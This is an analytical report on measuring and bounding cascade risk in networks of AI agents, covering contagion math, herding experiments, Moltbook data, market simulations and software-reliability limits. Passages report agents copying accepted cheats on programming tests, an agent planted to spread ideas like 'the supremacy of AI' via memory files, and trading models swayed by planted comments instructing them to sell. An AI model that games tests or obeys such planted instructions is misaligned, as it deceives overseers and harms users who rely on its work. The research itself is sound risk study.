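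Recovery matters just as much. If a failing agent can influence each of n neighbours with probability q in every round, and it keeps failing for D rounds, then

λ = n × [1 − (1 − q)^D],

because (1 − q)^D is the chance that a neighbour resists every time. With 4.5 neighbours and a q of 0.2, λ is 0.9 if agents recover after one round and 2.2 if they recover after three. A change in recovery time alone can therefore move a system from cascades that die out to ones that may grow to its full size.

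Vaid's experiments provide some evidence about recovery. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record. When they stayed in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 percent and 32 percent. Replacing an agent's conversation may therefore remove most of the effect.

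Clearing an agent's conversation doesn't always remove a failure. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on, and these ideas can persist because agents write them into their memory files. In one set of experiments, six agents worked together on a coding project, and one was told to spread an idea such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI. When that agent could contact only one other, which could then contact the rest, the idea often failed to spread from the second agent to the others. An agent can therefore adopt an idea without passing it on, in which case it raises the adoption rate but causes no further failures.

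Even these rates are closer to a worst case than to typical behaviour, because Papadopoulos and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find instructions that spread well. Selecting instructions this way tends to overstate contagion, as does studying an outbreak because it was large. The agents became almost immune when their own instructions included a short warning.

Agents that receive a bad output can also correct it. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) examined groups of four agents that answered questions in mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. A receiving agent sometimes repeated an earlier error, sometimes corrected it, and sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. They therefore estimated separate effects for messages from correct and incorrect senders. Their method predicted errors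 in the final answer somewhat better than the baseline, with an AUC about 0.05 higher on average. A model with one fixed chance of transmission per link would not capture these differences between agents' responses.

The average number of contacts can also be misleading if a few agents have far more than the rest. In a large random network where one agent in 100 has 200 links and the others have four each, the average is about six. With a 5 percent chance of transmission per link, λ appears to be 0.3. But an agent reached by following a link is much more likely than a randomly chosen agent to have 200 links, so it has 69 further links on average. Once a cascade has begun to spread, each failure causes about 3.4 more on average.

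A direct measurement of λ would compare many networks that contain a planted cheater with otherwise identical networks that have none. If λ is below 1 and overlaps between neighbours are rare, the planted agent causes an average of λ/(1 − λ) additional agents to cheat, which is the mean cascade size minus the planted agent. For example, four extra cheaters per network would imply a λ of 0.8. Vaid's networks all had a planted cheater, so they do not allow this comparison.

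### Herding in parallel worlds

Failures can also spread without direct links, when every agent sees a running total of what others have chosen. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose songs in several separate online markets. Their version used 48 newly generated songs, which agents knew only by title and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

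Hashemi and colleagues created 17 separate "worlds" for each of 13 language models, with 168,480 agents in total. In one world, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing any recommendations. In eight others, each with 720 agents, they saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In the last eight, also with 720 agents each, they saw these counts with the most recommended songs at the top of the list.

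To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations, p, with its share when agents chose independently, p₀:

divergence = Σ p ln(p/p₀).

The divergence is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. On average, it was about nine times the human figure from Music Lab when agents saw only the counts, and about four times when the list was also sorted by popularity. Models that reason at length before answering diverged much less than the others. With the sorted list, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as much as humans did.

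The eight parallel worlds also show how much of an outcome is due to chance. All began with the same songs and model, but different songs became popular in each. With the ordered list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did, for every model. Differences between worlds were more than twice as large as among humans for the models without extended reasoning, but only modestly larger for the reasoning models.

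In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds, where the participants were human, the ranking of songs moved closer to their independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. The agents' rankings did not move consistently in either direction when the list was in order of popularity. Hashemi and colleagues caution that they might still correct in a longer run. The comparison with humans is also loose, because people listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the agents recommended them.

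For calibration, the parallel worlds are more useful than the human comparison. The 2008 crisis happened once, so economists cannot tell how much worse it might have been with slightly different luck. Hashemi and colleagues had eight parallel worlds, so they could observe that kind of variation directly. But eight are too few to measure the tail of the distribution, because an outcome with a 10 percent chance in each world would be missing from all eight 43 percent of the time.

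### A live population

Outside the laboratory, the largest public dataset comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site where AI agents write the posts and comments. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents, from the site's creation on 27 January 2026 to 6 October.

The number of comments per post has a heavy tail. In the launch phase, the largest threads closely followed a power law with an exponent of about 2.0. Over the whole period the fitted exponent was 2.22, but a lognormal distribution or a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted better than a pure power law. The software that De Marzo and colleagues used reports the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the tail index α, so α is about 1.0 for the launch phase and 1.2 for the whole period.

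Confusing the two exponents would cause a large error. With a tail index of 1.22, about 0.36 percent of threads with at least 100 comments would exceed 10,000. Mistaking 2.22 for the tail index would put the share at 0.0036 percent, a hundred times lower.

A model calibrated on the launch phase would instead have overestimated the share of giant threads later on. The number of weekly active agents peaked at around 124,000 and then fell to less than a tenth of that, so the system was far from stationary. The lognormal shape may come partly from combining the busy launch with the quieter months that followed.

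Larger threads on Moltbook were much wider than smaller ones but only slightly deeper, which is inconsistent with a critical branching process (one with λ = 1). In a critical process, the depth of a tree (its longest chain of replies) and its width (the most comments at any one level) both grow as the square root of its size, so a thread four times as large should be twice as deep and twice as wide. On Moltbook, depth grew as size to the power 0.1 and width as size to the power 1.1, so a thread four times as large was 15 percent deeper and 4.6 times as wide. In both cases, depth multiplied by width is roughly proportional to the number of comments, so an analyst who checked only that product could have mistaken the threads for critical cascades.

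*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 93.8 percent of comments in an early two-week sample replied directly to a post, so the size of a thread mainly measures how much attention the post attracted. If we count each of these comments as the start of a cascade and every other comment as caused by the one it answered, λ is only about 0.06. This estimate leaves out indirect influence, because an agent may comment on a post that earlier activity made more prominent without replying to any earlier comment.

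De Marzo and colleagues test the shape of only those threads with fewer than 100 comments, because their records of larger ones may be incomplete. The larger threads, which matter most for the tail, make up 0.49 percent of posts but contain about 62 percent of comments.

They also warn that misinformation on Moltbook could persist indefinitely and reach every agent through hubs. In theory, even a very small chance of transmission per link is enough for an outbreak if the number of links per agent has a heavy enough tail. That result applies to an infinitely large network in which every link transmits with the same probability. Their data cover activity and popularity but not this probability, so the warning is about a possible weakness, not spread they observed.

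It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting on their own. Moltbook agents normally wake at regular intervals, so Li treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human involvement. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3 percent looked autonomous and 54.8 percent looked human-influenced. The method is indirect, but evidence from a 44-hour shutdown supports it. Agents that had posted irregularly returned first, as one would expect if people were operating them.

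A few accounts can also distort the totals. Li found that four accounts had written 32 percent of all comments in the sample. The spam-flooded posts that De Marzo and colleagues excluded from their analysis were only 0.8 percent of posts but held about half of the stored comments. Measured cascade sizes on such a site therefore depend on how an analyst defines spam, just as the number of banking crises depends on how economists define a crisis.

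### What repeated experiments can replace

Experiments remove several of the obstacles that make historical crises hard to use. The researcher knows where each cascade began, can record every message, and can let the cascade run without a rescue. Random assignment separates contagion from a shared cause. Researchers can also repeat an experiment to get the independent observations that banking history lacks, and with enough of them even the error in λ can become small.

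Measuring rare outcomes is feasible but takes many agents. Suppose one world in 1,000 ends with almost every agent making the same harmful choice. A researcher would need 10,000 worlds to expect ten such outcomes. At 720 agents per world, that is 7.2 million, about 43 times as many as in the herding experiment. The researcher could then measure the tail of the experimental system directly, without assuming that large cascades follow the same law as small ones.

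Applying results from an experimental system to a real one is harder. In the experiments, nobody loses money if an agent recommends a dull song or fails a programming test. In a real ecosystem, owners might disconnect their agents as losses grew, which could stop a cascade or, if the agents provided essential services, make it worse. An experiment without such losses cannot show a change like the one Danielsson describes, in which banks stop seeking profit and try to survive. Researchers could add financial incentives or simulate a market, but they would still have to decide how owners respond.

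Researchers also choose how the agents are connected and which models they run on. Vaid gave every agent six neighbours, and Hashemi and colleagues used one model per population. Real agents have uneven numbers of contacts, share tools and run on a mixture of models. Without data on these links, even a carefully measured chance of transmission is not enough to calculate λ for the real ecosystem.

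Small experiments can also miss failures that occur only at scale. If all agents use a payment service that overloads only after 1,000 of them have failed, experiments on 256-agent networks will never reveal the overload, just as small cascades did not reveal the shared controller in system B. A larger experiment with a realistic copy of the service could reveal it.

Finally, developers keep replacing the models. In the herding experiment, models that scored higher on a general measure of capability diverged less from independent judgement, with a rank correlation of −0.85 when the list was sorted by popularity. That might help predict how a new model will behave, but Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, direct communication and incentives could make even the more capable models susceptible. Rankings can also change from one experiment to another. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an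 accepted cheat in Vaid's tests, but Vaid cites a study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers would therefore have to repeat the measurements for each new model, and again when agents running on different models begin to work together.

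## Building a model of an agent ecosystem from borrowed parameters

Experiments on AI agents provide only some of the numbers that a cascade model needs. For example, to estimate how millions of investment agents would affect the stock market, a modeller also has to know how far prices fall when many of them sell at once, which nobody has observed. The modeller can take the missing numbers from human markets and combine them with the experimental results in a simulation.

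*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models AI agents that manage the portfolios of ordinary clients, and sets each part of the model from separate evidence, such as figures on chatbot use or studies of stock trades. Kohli, an independent researcher, describes the model as calibrated, but in a weaker sense than models of power grids are. Dobson and Carreras used thousands of recorded cascades to estimate how outages spread, and compared their model's output with the recorded sizes. Kohli has no recorded cascades to compare the whole model with. The model could be wrong even if every part were right under the conditions in which researchers measured it. For instance, the figures for how sales move prices come from investors who sold for many different reasons, whereas the agents would often be selling for the same one.

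### How one fall in prices leads to another

The simulation covers 20 large US stocks. Its agents are simple formulas, not language models. Each agent's view of which stocks will do well has three parts: one common to all AI models, one specific to the company that provides the agent's model, and one specific to the client. An agent acts on a new view only after a conversation with its client, and these conversations are more likely when the market has just moved sharply.

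The agents also check their clients' risk every day. Half have a volatility target, which makes them sell shares when recent price swings exceed a limit. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's exposure after the portfolio falls 15 percent from its peak.

These rules can create a loop. A fall in prices raises volatility and pushes some clients past their loss limits. Their agents sell at the same time, which lowers prices further and triggers more sales. The loop gain, κ, is the further fall, in percent, that each 1 percent fall causes through these sales. If κ is constant and below 1, an initial fall of 1 percent grows to a total fall of 1/(1 − κ) percent. This is the formula for the mean size of a cascade, with κ in place of λ.

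Kohli derives κ for a rule that sells in proportion to losses, in a market where prices respond in proportion to sales:

κ = s × π × ε × I.

Here s is the share of the market that agents manage, and π is the fraction of that share under the rule. For each 1 percent fall in prices, agents following the rule sell ε percent of the wealth it covers, and selling 1 percent of the whole market lowers prices by I percent.

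Suppose that agents manage 10 percent of the market, half of that wealth is under the rule, and ε is 1.2. If I is 1, then κ is 0.06 and the loop turns a 1 percent fall into a 1.06 percent fall. If I is 10, then κ is 0.6 and the same initial fall grows to 2.5 percent. With I still at 10, κ would reach 1 once agents managed about 17 percent of the market, and beyond that point a fall would continue until something outside the loop stopped it.

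### Measured, borrowed and free parameters

Kohli's parameters differ greatly in how much evidence supports them. The table shows the most important ones.

| Parameter | Baseline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' shares | Largest has 80.5% | Measured: worldwide chatbot use, September 2026 |
| Correlation between models' views | 0.48 | Measured: language models' answers to trading scenarios |
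| Price impact | Square-root law | Borrowed: large orders in human markets |
| Market turnover | 100% a year | Borrowed: US share trading, 2015–2019 |
| Clients' attention | Rises after large price moves | Borrowed: studies of human investors |
| Share of the market run by agents | 5% | Free: varied from 1% to 15% |
| Agents with each risk rule | 50% and 30% | Free in practice |

Even the measured parameters come from somewhat different settings. The 80.5 percent figure covers all chatbot use, not just financial advice. The largest provider receives only 40 percent of spending by businesses that build products on AI models.

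The correlation comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 scenarios about trading one stock, and removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between price and value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over many models could not reduce this below 0.010, because the models tended to deviate in the same direction. Kohli uses the ratio of the two variances, about 0.48, as the correlation between providers' views, and applies it to views on 20 stocks that persist from day to day. The original experiment covered only one stock and did not test whether views persist. It also found higher correlations between more capable models, and it included no model more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so 0.48 may be too low for current models.

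Parameters borrowed from people may not suit agents. Kohli has the agents turn over their portfolios about once a year, close to the 75 percent annual turnover that researchers found for households. Agents that make trading effortless might trade far more.

Nobody knows what share of the market agents will manage, so Kohli treats it as a scenario. The fraction of agents that follow each risk rule is also a modeling choice. Kohli cites research on funds that manage volatility, which can show how such a rule works but not how many future agents will use it.

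Matching the simulation to past stock prices doesn't narrow these choices much. In one ten-year run, the index's annual volatility was 19.5 percent without agents and 19.7 percent when agents managed 15 percent of the market. An analyst comparing those figures with real volatility could not tell which version was more realistic.

### The losses, and how much depends on price impact

Kohli's main measure of loss counts only the fall in the index that the agents' own trading causes over five days. It is the size of fall that only the worst 1 percent of cases exceed. The loss is 62 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when agents manage 1 percent of the market, 141 when they manage 5 percent and 216 when they manage 15 percent.

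Falls of this size are far from a systemic crisis. About 250 five-day periods begin each year, one on each trading day, so two or three a year are in the worst 1 percent. To estimate the chance of a crash, a modeller would have to look much further into the simulation's tail, where the result depends even more on the assumptions.

The estimates are also noisy, because the worst 1 percent of a five-year run consists of only about 13 overlapping periods. With the same settings and a share of 5 percent, another set of runs gave 195 basis points instead of 141. Unlike a historian, a modeller can run more years. One five-year run takes about eight seconds on a single processor core, so 1,000 runs would take a little over two hours.

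More runs would not help if the formula for price impact were wrong. Kohli's baseline is the square-root law:

fall in price = Y × daily volatility × √(unabsorbed sales / daily volume).

Unabsorbed sales are those that buyers have not yet taken up, and Kohli sets the coefficient Y to 1. If daily volatility is 1 percent, unabsorbed sales of 1 percent of a day's volume lower the price by 0.1 percent, and sales of a full day's volume lower it by 1 percent. The price therefore falls only ten times as far when sales are a hundred times larger. Because each additional sale lowers the price less than the one before, κ shrinks as selling builds up, which makes cascades self-limiting.

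Kohli also ran a version in which prices respond in proportion to sales and every agent uses the risk rules. The loss then rose 3.4-fold, from 308 basis points at a share of 5 percent to 1,052 at 20 percent. Under the square-root law, quadrupling the share would roughly double the loss. Most of the increase comes directly from agents having more to sell. The loop adds little, because the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which implies a multiplier of 1.06.

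The square-root law also doesn't guarantee that cascades stop. In another version, buyers withdraw when the market becomes volatile, so a day's sales can move prices up to twice as much as usual. The loss at a share of 5 percent was 247 basis points. When Kohli raised the maximum to three times the usual effect, the agents' effect on prices grew without limit in one of the three simulated markets, and that market collapsed.

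### What past crashes suggest

*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) shows that ordinary trades reveal little about price impact in a crash. It compares a square-root formula and a linear one, fitted to the same sample of more than 400,000 orders in US stocks from 2001 to 2005. The square-root formula fits somewhat better overall, but the linear one fits slightly better for the largest 1 percent of orders in the most active stocks.

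In October 1987, investors using an automatic strategy called portfolio insurance sold into a falling market, much as Kohli's agents do. Over four days, they sold about two thirds of a normal day's volume, and prices fell by 32 percent. The square-root formula predicts a fall of 1.3 percent from sales of that size, and the linear one predicts 18.3 percent. Another formula Kyle and Obizhaeva tried, with the same form as Kohli's baseline, predicts 1.1 percent.

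This is evidence against using the square-root law in a crash, but not proof. Other sellers, or news, may have caused much of the fall in 1987. The linear formula also has large errors. It predicts a fall of 63 percent for the crash of 1929, when prices fell by 25 percent, and 0.6 percent for the "flash crash" of 2010, when they fell by 5.1 percent.

In Kyle and Obizhaeva's linear formula, selling a given fraction of daily volume has a larger effect in busier markets, and the stock market as a whole is the busiest of all. Kohli's linear version changes only the exponent, so it leaves out this effect. With Y at 1, it would predict a fall of about 0.9 percent for the sales of 1987, even less than the square-root law predicts. If Kyle and Obizhaeva are right, the true losses could lie well outside the range of Kohli's variations.

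It is also unclear which formula suits thousands of agents selling together. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) contrasts the square-root law, which describes one large order split into pieces, with the linear relation between average price changes and the market's overall imbalance between buying and selling. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, says that there are no data on the liquidity impact of large trades.

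### A held-out test inside the simulation

Kohli proposes an index that a financial supervisor could calculate from public prices and the total trades of all agents:

index = Y × daily volatility × √(standard deviation of agents' daily trades) / (1 − κ).

To test the index, Kohli created 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen parameters, including the number of providers, the agents' share of the market and the strength of price impact. Kohli used the index from the first half of each economy to forecast the loss in the second half, fitting the forecasting formula to 160 economies and testing it on the other 80. The R² on those 80 was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The agents' share of the market alone gave an R² of 0.23, and provider concentration alone gave −0.01.

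The 80 economies were new to the forecasting formula, but they followed the same rules as the other 160, including the square-root law that is built into the index. The result therefore shows only that the index works for many parameter values if the model has the right form. Mignola and colleagues' simulated test of bank models had the same weakness.

Even within the simulation, the test provides almost no evidence about the multiplier. Removing 1/(1 − κ) from the index left the R² at 0.56 because κ was small in these economies. The test could therefore miss an error in the loop gain.

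*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) derives predictions from equations and checks them in a simulation of 500 institutions and 1,000 random traders. It similarly calls checks beyond the range of its exact solutions "out-of-sample validation". Checking predictions in a simulation can reveal mistakes in the mathematics, but not whether real traders behave like the simulated ones.

Kohli also added agents to a replay of actual stock returns from seven periods of market stress. With a share of 10 percent, the agents deepened the 2020 crash by 858 basis points, but made the lowest point of the 2008 crisis 148 basis points shallower because they had sold early and begun to buy again. These figures cannot be checked against history, since no such agents were trading at the time. The actual returns also include the effect of human-run funds with similar risk rules, and the simulation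 treats that effect as part of the stocks' underlying value.

Kohli calls the model "a calibrated simulation, not an estimate from data on agentic flows", because such data do not yet exist at scale.

### Ranking causes and remedies

The model's comparisons of causes and remedies are more convincing than its estimates of the size of a loss. Kohli can run the same market twice, with the same clients, views and underlying returns, and change only one thing, so most of the random variation cancels out.

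Kohli's preferred remedy spreads agents' sales over five days, gives clients different settings for their risk rules, and limits agents' trading once it becomes heavy. Together, these changes reduced the loss by 63 percent. Across 14 variations of the model's assumptions, the loss without the remedy ranged from 93 to 309 basis points, but the remedy always reduced it by between 59 and 70 percent. A supervisor could therefore have good reason to prefer this remedy without knowing the size of the risk, provided the selling really comes from risk rules like those in the model.

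Replacing the actual mix of providers with ten equal ones barely changed the loss. An agent that likes one stock usually buys it by selling another, so shared views cause crowding in particular stocks but little selling across the whole market. The risk rules, in contrast, make agents sell everything at once. Concentration matters much more if one provider's model makes an error. A false pessimistic signal to a provider with 80 percent of agents lowered prices by up to 105 basis points, compared with 19 for one of ten equal providers.

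The simulation also corrected a prediction from simpler mathematics, which had suggested that slower selling would help most with volatility targets. In the full model, slower selling reduced the loss from volatility targets by 19 percent, while varying their settings between clients reduced it by 65 percent. For drawdown rules, slower selling reduced the loss by 34 percent and varying the settings reduced it by 8 percent.

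Varying one assumption at a time gives a rough idea of which unknowns matter most:

| Assumption | Range tried | Loss in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the market run by agents | 1% to 15% | 62 to 216 |
| Strength of price impact (Y) | 0.5 to 1.5 | 93 to 309 |
| Market turnover per year | 68% to 165% | 235 to 143 |
| Sales that buyers absorb per day | 2% to 15% | 203 to 157 |
| Agents' extrapolation of recent returns | None to triple the baseline | 200 to 179 |

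The noise between runs makes the smaller differences unreliable, but the agents' share and price impact clearly matter most. Regulators could find out the share by asking investment platforms. Price impact is the more serious gap in knowledge, especially since the table doesn't account for a possible different formula. The parameters measured on AI models have little influence on the market-wide loss, so measuring them more precisely would hardly improve the estimate.

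### Language models as the traders

Ross and colleagues put real language models into a simulated market, so they could observe behaviour that Kohli had to assume. Each market had one stock and either random traders, copies of a single language model, or a mixture of both. The agents saw the current price and a noisy estimate of the stock's true value. During each run, the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then dropped to 90.

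The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language models among the traders rose. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round, all saying that the estimate of the stock's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value became five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how readily the models follow instructions.

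| | Kohli | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | Formulas | Language models and random traders |
| Measured on language models | Correlation, taken from Ross and colleagues | Correlation and response to mispricing |
| Rules that force sales after a fall | Yes | No |
| Number of stocks | 20 | 1 |
| Price impact | Square root of unabsorbed sales | Proportional to net orders |

Ross and colleagues found that two models from the same provider were not clearly more alike than two from different providers. This supports Kohli's doubts about diversifying providers, but the evidence is weak. The 21 pairs they compared all came from the same seven models, so one unusual model would affect six pairs.

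Both studies need an assumption about how trades move prices. A simulation with language models, 20 stocks and risk rules would be more realistic than either, but it would still need an assumption of this kind.

### Replacing borrowed parameters with estimates

Data on real agents' trades may soon be available. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, Democratic members of a US House committee have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission for its position on agentic trading by retail brokerage platforms. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reports that nearly half of the professional firms surveyed have generative AI in production.

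Kohli suggests estimating κ from how much agents sell after prices fall and how much prices fall on days when agents sell. This requires only market-wide totals, which platforms can add up without revealing any client's trades. But news can distort the estimate. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 2 percent and also makes agents sell, which lowers prices by another 0.2 percent. An analyst who attributed the whole 2.2 percent fall to the agents would estimate their impact at 11 times its actual size.

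Outages can help because they stop some trading for reasons unrelated to the market. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages in this way. SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 percent below average during eight major outages in 2023. The ChatGPT users were people asking for advice, but an outage at one provider of trading agents would allow the same comparison.

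A platform could also run its own experiments. It could randomly assign clients to different volatility limits and measure how much more the agents with strict limits sell after a fall. To measure price impact, it could randomly choose the days on which its agents make routine sales, so that the timing is unrelated to the news. If the sales came to 1 percent of a day's volume, the square-root law would predict a price fall of a tenth of the daily volatility. Detecting that reliably would take about 800 independent observations. A platform that randomized separately for each of 500 stocks could collect them within days. Measuring the impact on the market as a whole would take more than three years, because each day provides only one observation.

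The modeller would then fix every parameter and, for each later day of heavy falls, forecast how much agents will sell and how far their sales will lower prices. If agents sold four times as much on one such day as on another, under similar conditions, the square-root law predicts twice the effect on prices and the linear law four times. Large daily falls are common enough that the modeller could test these predictions long before a crash, although a formula that passed could still fail in a crash if buyers withdrew.

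## Setting limits when no crisis has occurred

An analyst who cannot estimate the probability of a crisis may still be able to put an upper limit on that probability or on the loss. The limit can come from a period without crises, a weak assumption about the shape of the tail, or a cap on what agents can do.

### The rule of three

Suppose that n independent trials have produced no failures. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

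(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without one, the upper limit on the risk is 1 percent. The paper advises using the rule for more than 30 trials. At 30, the rule gives 10 percent, while the exact limit is 9.5 percent.

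If crises can happen at any time, at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of T years without one is e^(−rT). Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit on r of about 3/T, by the same reasoning as the Poisson intervals for banking crises. One year without a crisis rules out only rates above three a year. Three years without one, a generous estimate of how long large agent ecosystems have existed, rules out rates above one a year. Ruling out rates above one per century takes 300 years without a crisis.

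A Bayesian calculation is hardly more encouraging. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program's failure rate and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The observer should therefore assign a 50% chance to the program lasting at least as long again as it already has. After three years without a crisis, the same formula gives a one in four chance of a crisis in the next year.

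That figure seems too high for most systems, because people usually know something about a system before they observe it. But an estimate that includes this prior knowledge depends almost entirely on it. Suppose an analyst uses the same family of priors as Littlewood and Strigini and gives even odds of a crisis within 100 years. Three years without a crisis would lower the estimated chance of one in the next year from 0.99 percent to 0.96 percent.

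### Why a million agents are not a million trials

If a million agents run for a year and none of them fails, n is a million for failures that strike each agent independently, and the risk of such a failure is below three in a million. For a flaw in a model that all the agents share, n is one. If such a flaw has a probability q of disabling all of them in a given year, a year without failures excludes only values of q above 95 percent. If the agents run on models from three companies, and each company's models fail independently of the others', n is three and the limit is 63 percent.

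A recent test of AI models shows how strongly such failures can cluster. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official web pages about nine chemical substances and list the hazard warnings. Each model saw each page ten times. The weakest model made 30 errors, all from getting the same three substances wrong every time. The best model made no errors in 90 runs. If those runs were independent, the rule of three would put its error rate below 3.3 percent. If runs on the same substance always give the same result, there were only nine trials, and the limit rises to 28 percent. Tunctürk and colleagues warn that the 267 valid runs across all three models may be worth as few as nine independent ones.

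A clean record can also have explanations other than safety. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a faulty test generator that never produces the inputs on which the system fails. An assessor has to rule out such explanations with other evidence before giving the record much weight. For agents, one such explanation is that they have not yet faced a severe shock.

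### New versions weaken the record

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same during and after the trials. Developers of AI agents keep changing the models, their instructions, and the software that routes requests among them. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that each of these changes can invalidate an earlier assessment, and recommends that any claim of reliability state which version it covers and which changes require a new assessment. If a developer releases a new model every four months and the analyst counts only the current version's record, the analyst can never rule out rates below nine crises a year.

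Discarding a program's test record after a fix can be too lenient. Suppose engineers must show that a program's failure probability is below one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 successful trials in a row. The program fails on trial 500, and they fix the fault. They need about 3,000 more successes if they start again from zero, but about 4,240 more if they keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recommends keeping the failure on the record for this reason.

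Neither approach covers a change that makes the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) suggests asking experts how much a change is likely to have affected reliability. If engineers have separate evidence that a new model is at most three times as likely to cause a crisis as its predecessor, the predecessor's limit of one crisis per century becomes a limit of three per century for the new model.

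### The same problem in safety-critical software

Engineers who certify aircraft software met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a requirement that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion, which implies an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A single test copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one failure. The requirement is not excessive, because even a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours implies, by Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, a 10 percent chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

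When testers fix faults during the test, they find the common ones first, so each further fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of all faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

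A million agents running the same software would encounter a fault that rare about once every two days. Wide use is therefore very effective at exposing flaws that strike agents one at a time, but much less effective at exposing a flaw that stays harmless until a rare event triggers it in all of them at once.

Engineers have also tried to build reliable systems from less reliable parts. Several teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on the answer that most versions give. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But suppose they fail together once in 10 million hours, because the teams made similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli point out that a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal this. The chance of seeing no joint failure would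 be 92 percent, even though the system would be over 300 times less reliable than the engineers had calculated.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. The same may be true of AI models from different companies.

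The limit that these results place on testing depends on the system and the available evidence. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Faster computers have made much longer tests possible, although doubts about whether the test itself is trustworthy then matter more. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some useful cases, though not in all. Those cases may include a short-lived program with a modest target, but they do not include an agent ecosystem that must avoid a crisis for a century.

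### When the conditions of use are uncertain

Even a long test can mislead if agents face different tasks in use. Tunctürk and colleagues handle this by working with ranges of probability. They divide tasks into groups of similar difficulty and estimate how common each group is in use. If m of M recorded tasks belong to a group, the group's share lies between

m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s).

Here s is a number of imaginary extra tasks, chosen in advance, that might all belong to the group or all lie outside it. With s = 2, two tasks out of ten give a range of 17 to 33 percent, while 200 out of 1,000 give 20.0 to 20.2 percent. For a kind of task that has never appeared, the range runs from zero to s/(M + s), where M is the number of tasks on record. This upper limit shrinks as the record grows, as it does under the rule of three.

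They also calculate a range for each agent's failure probability by trying many priors. A model of the whole system then combines the agents, allowing for failures with a shared cause and for errors in the rule that merges the agents' answers. In the chemical test, this rule was a majority vote. The estimated failure probability was 3.6 to 6.2 percent for the vote and 0.05 to 3.6 percent for the best model alone, so adding two weaker models did not clearly help.

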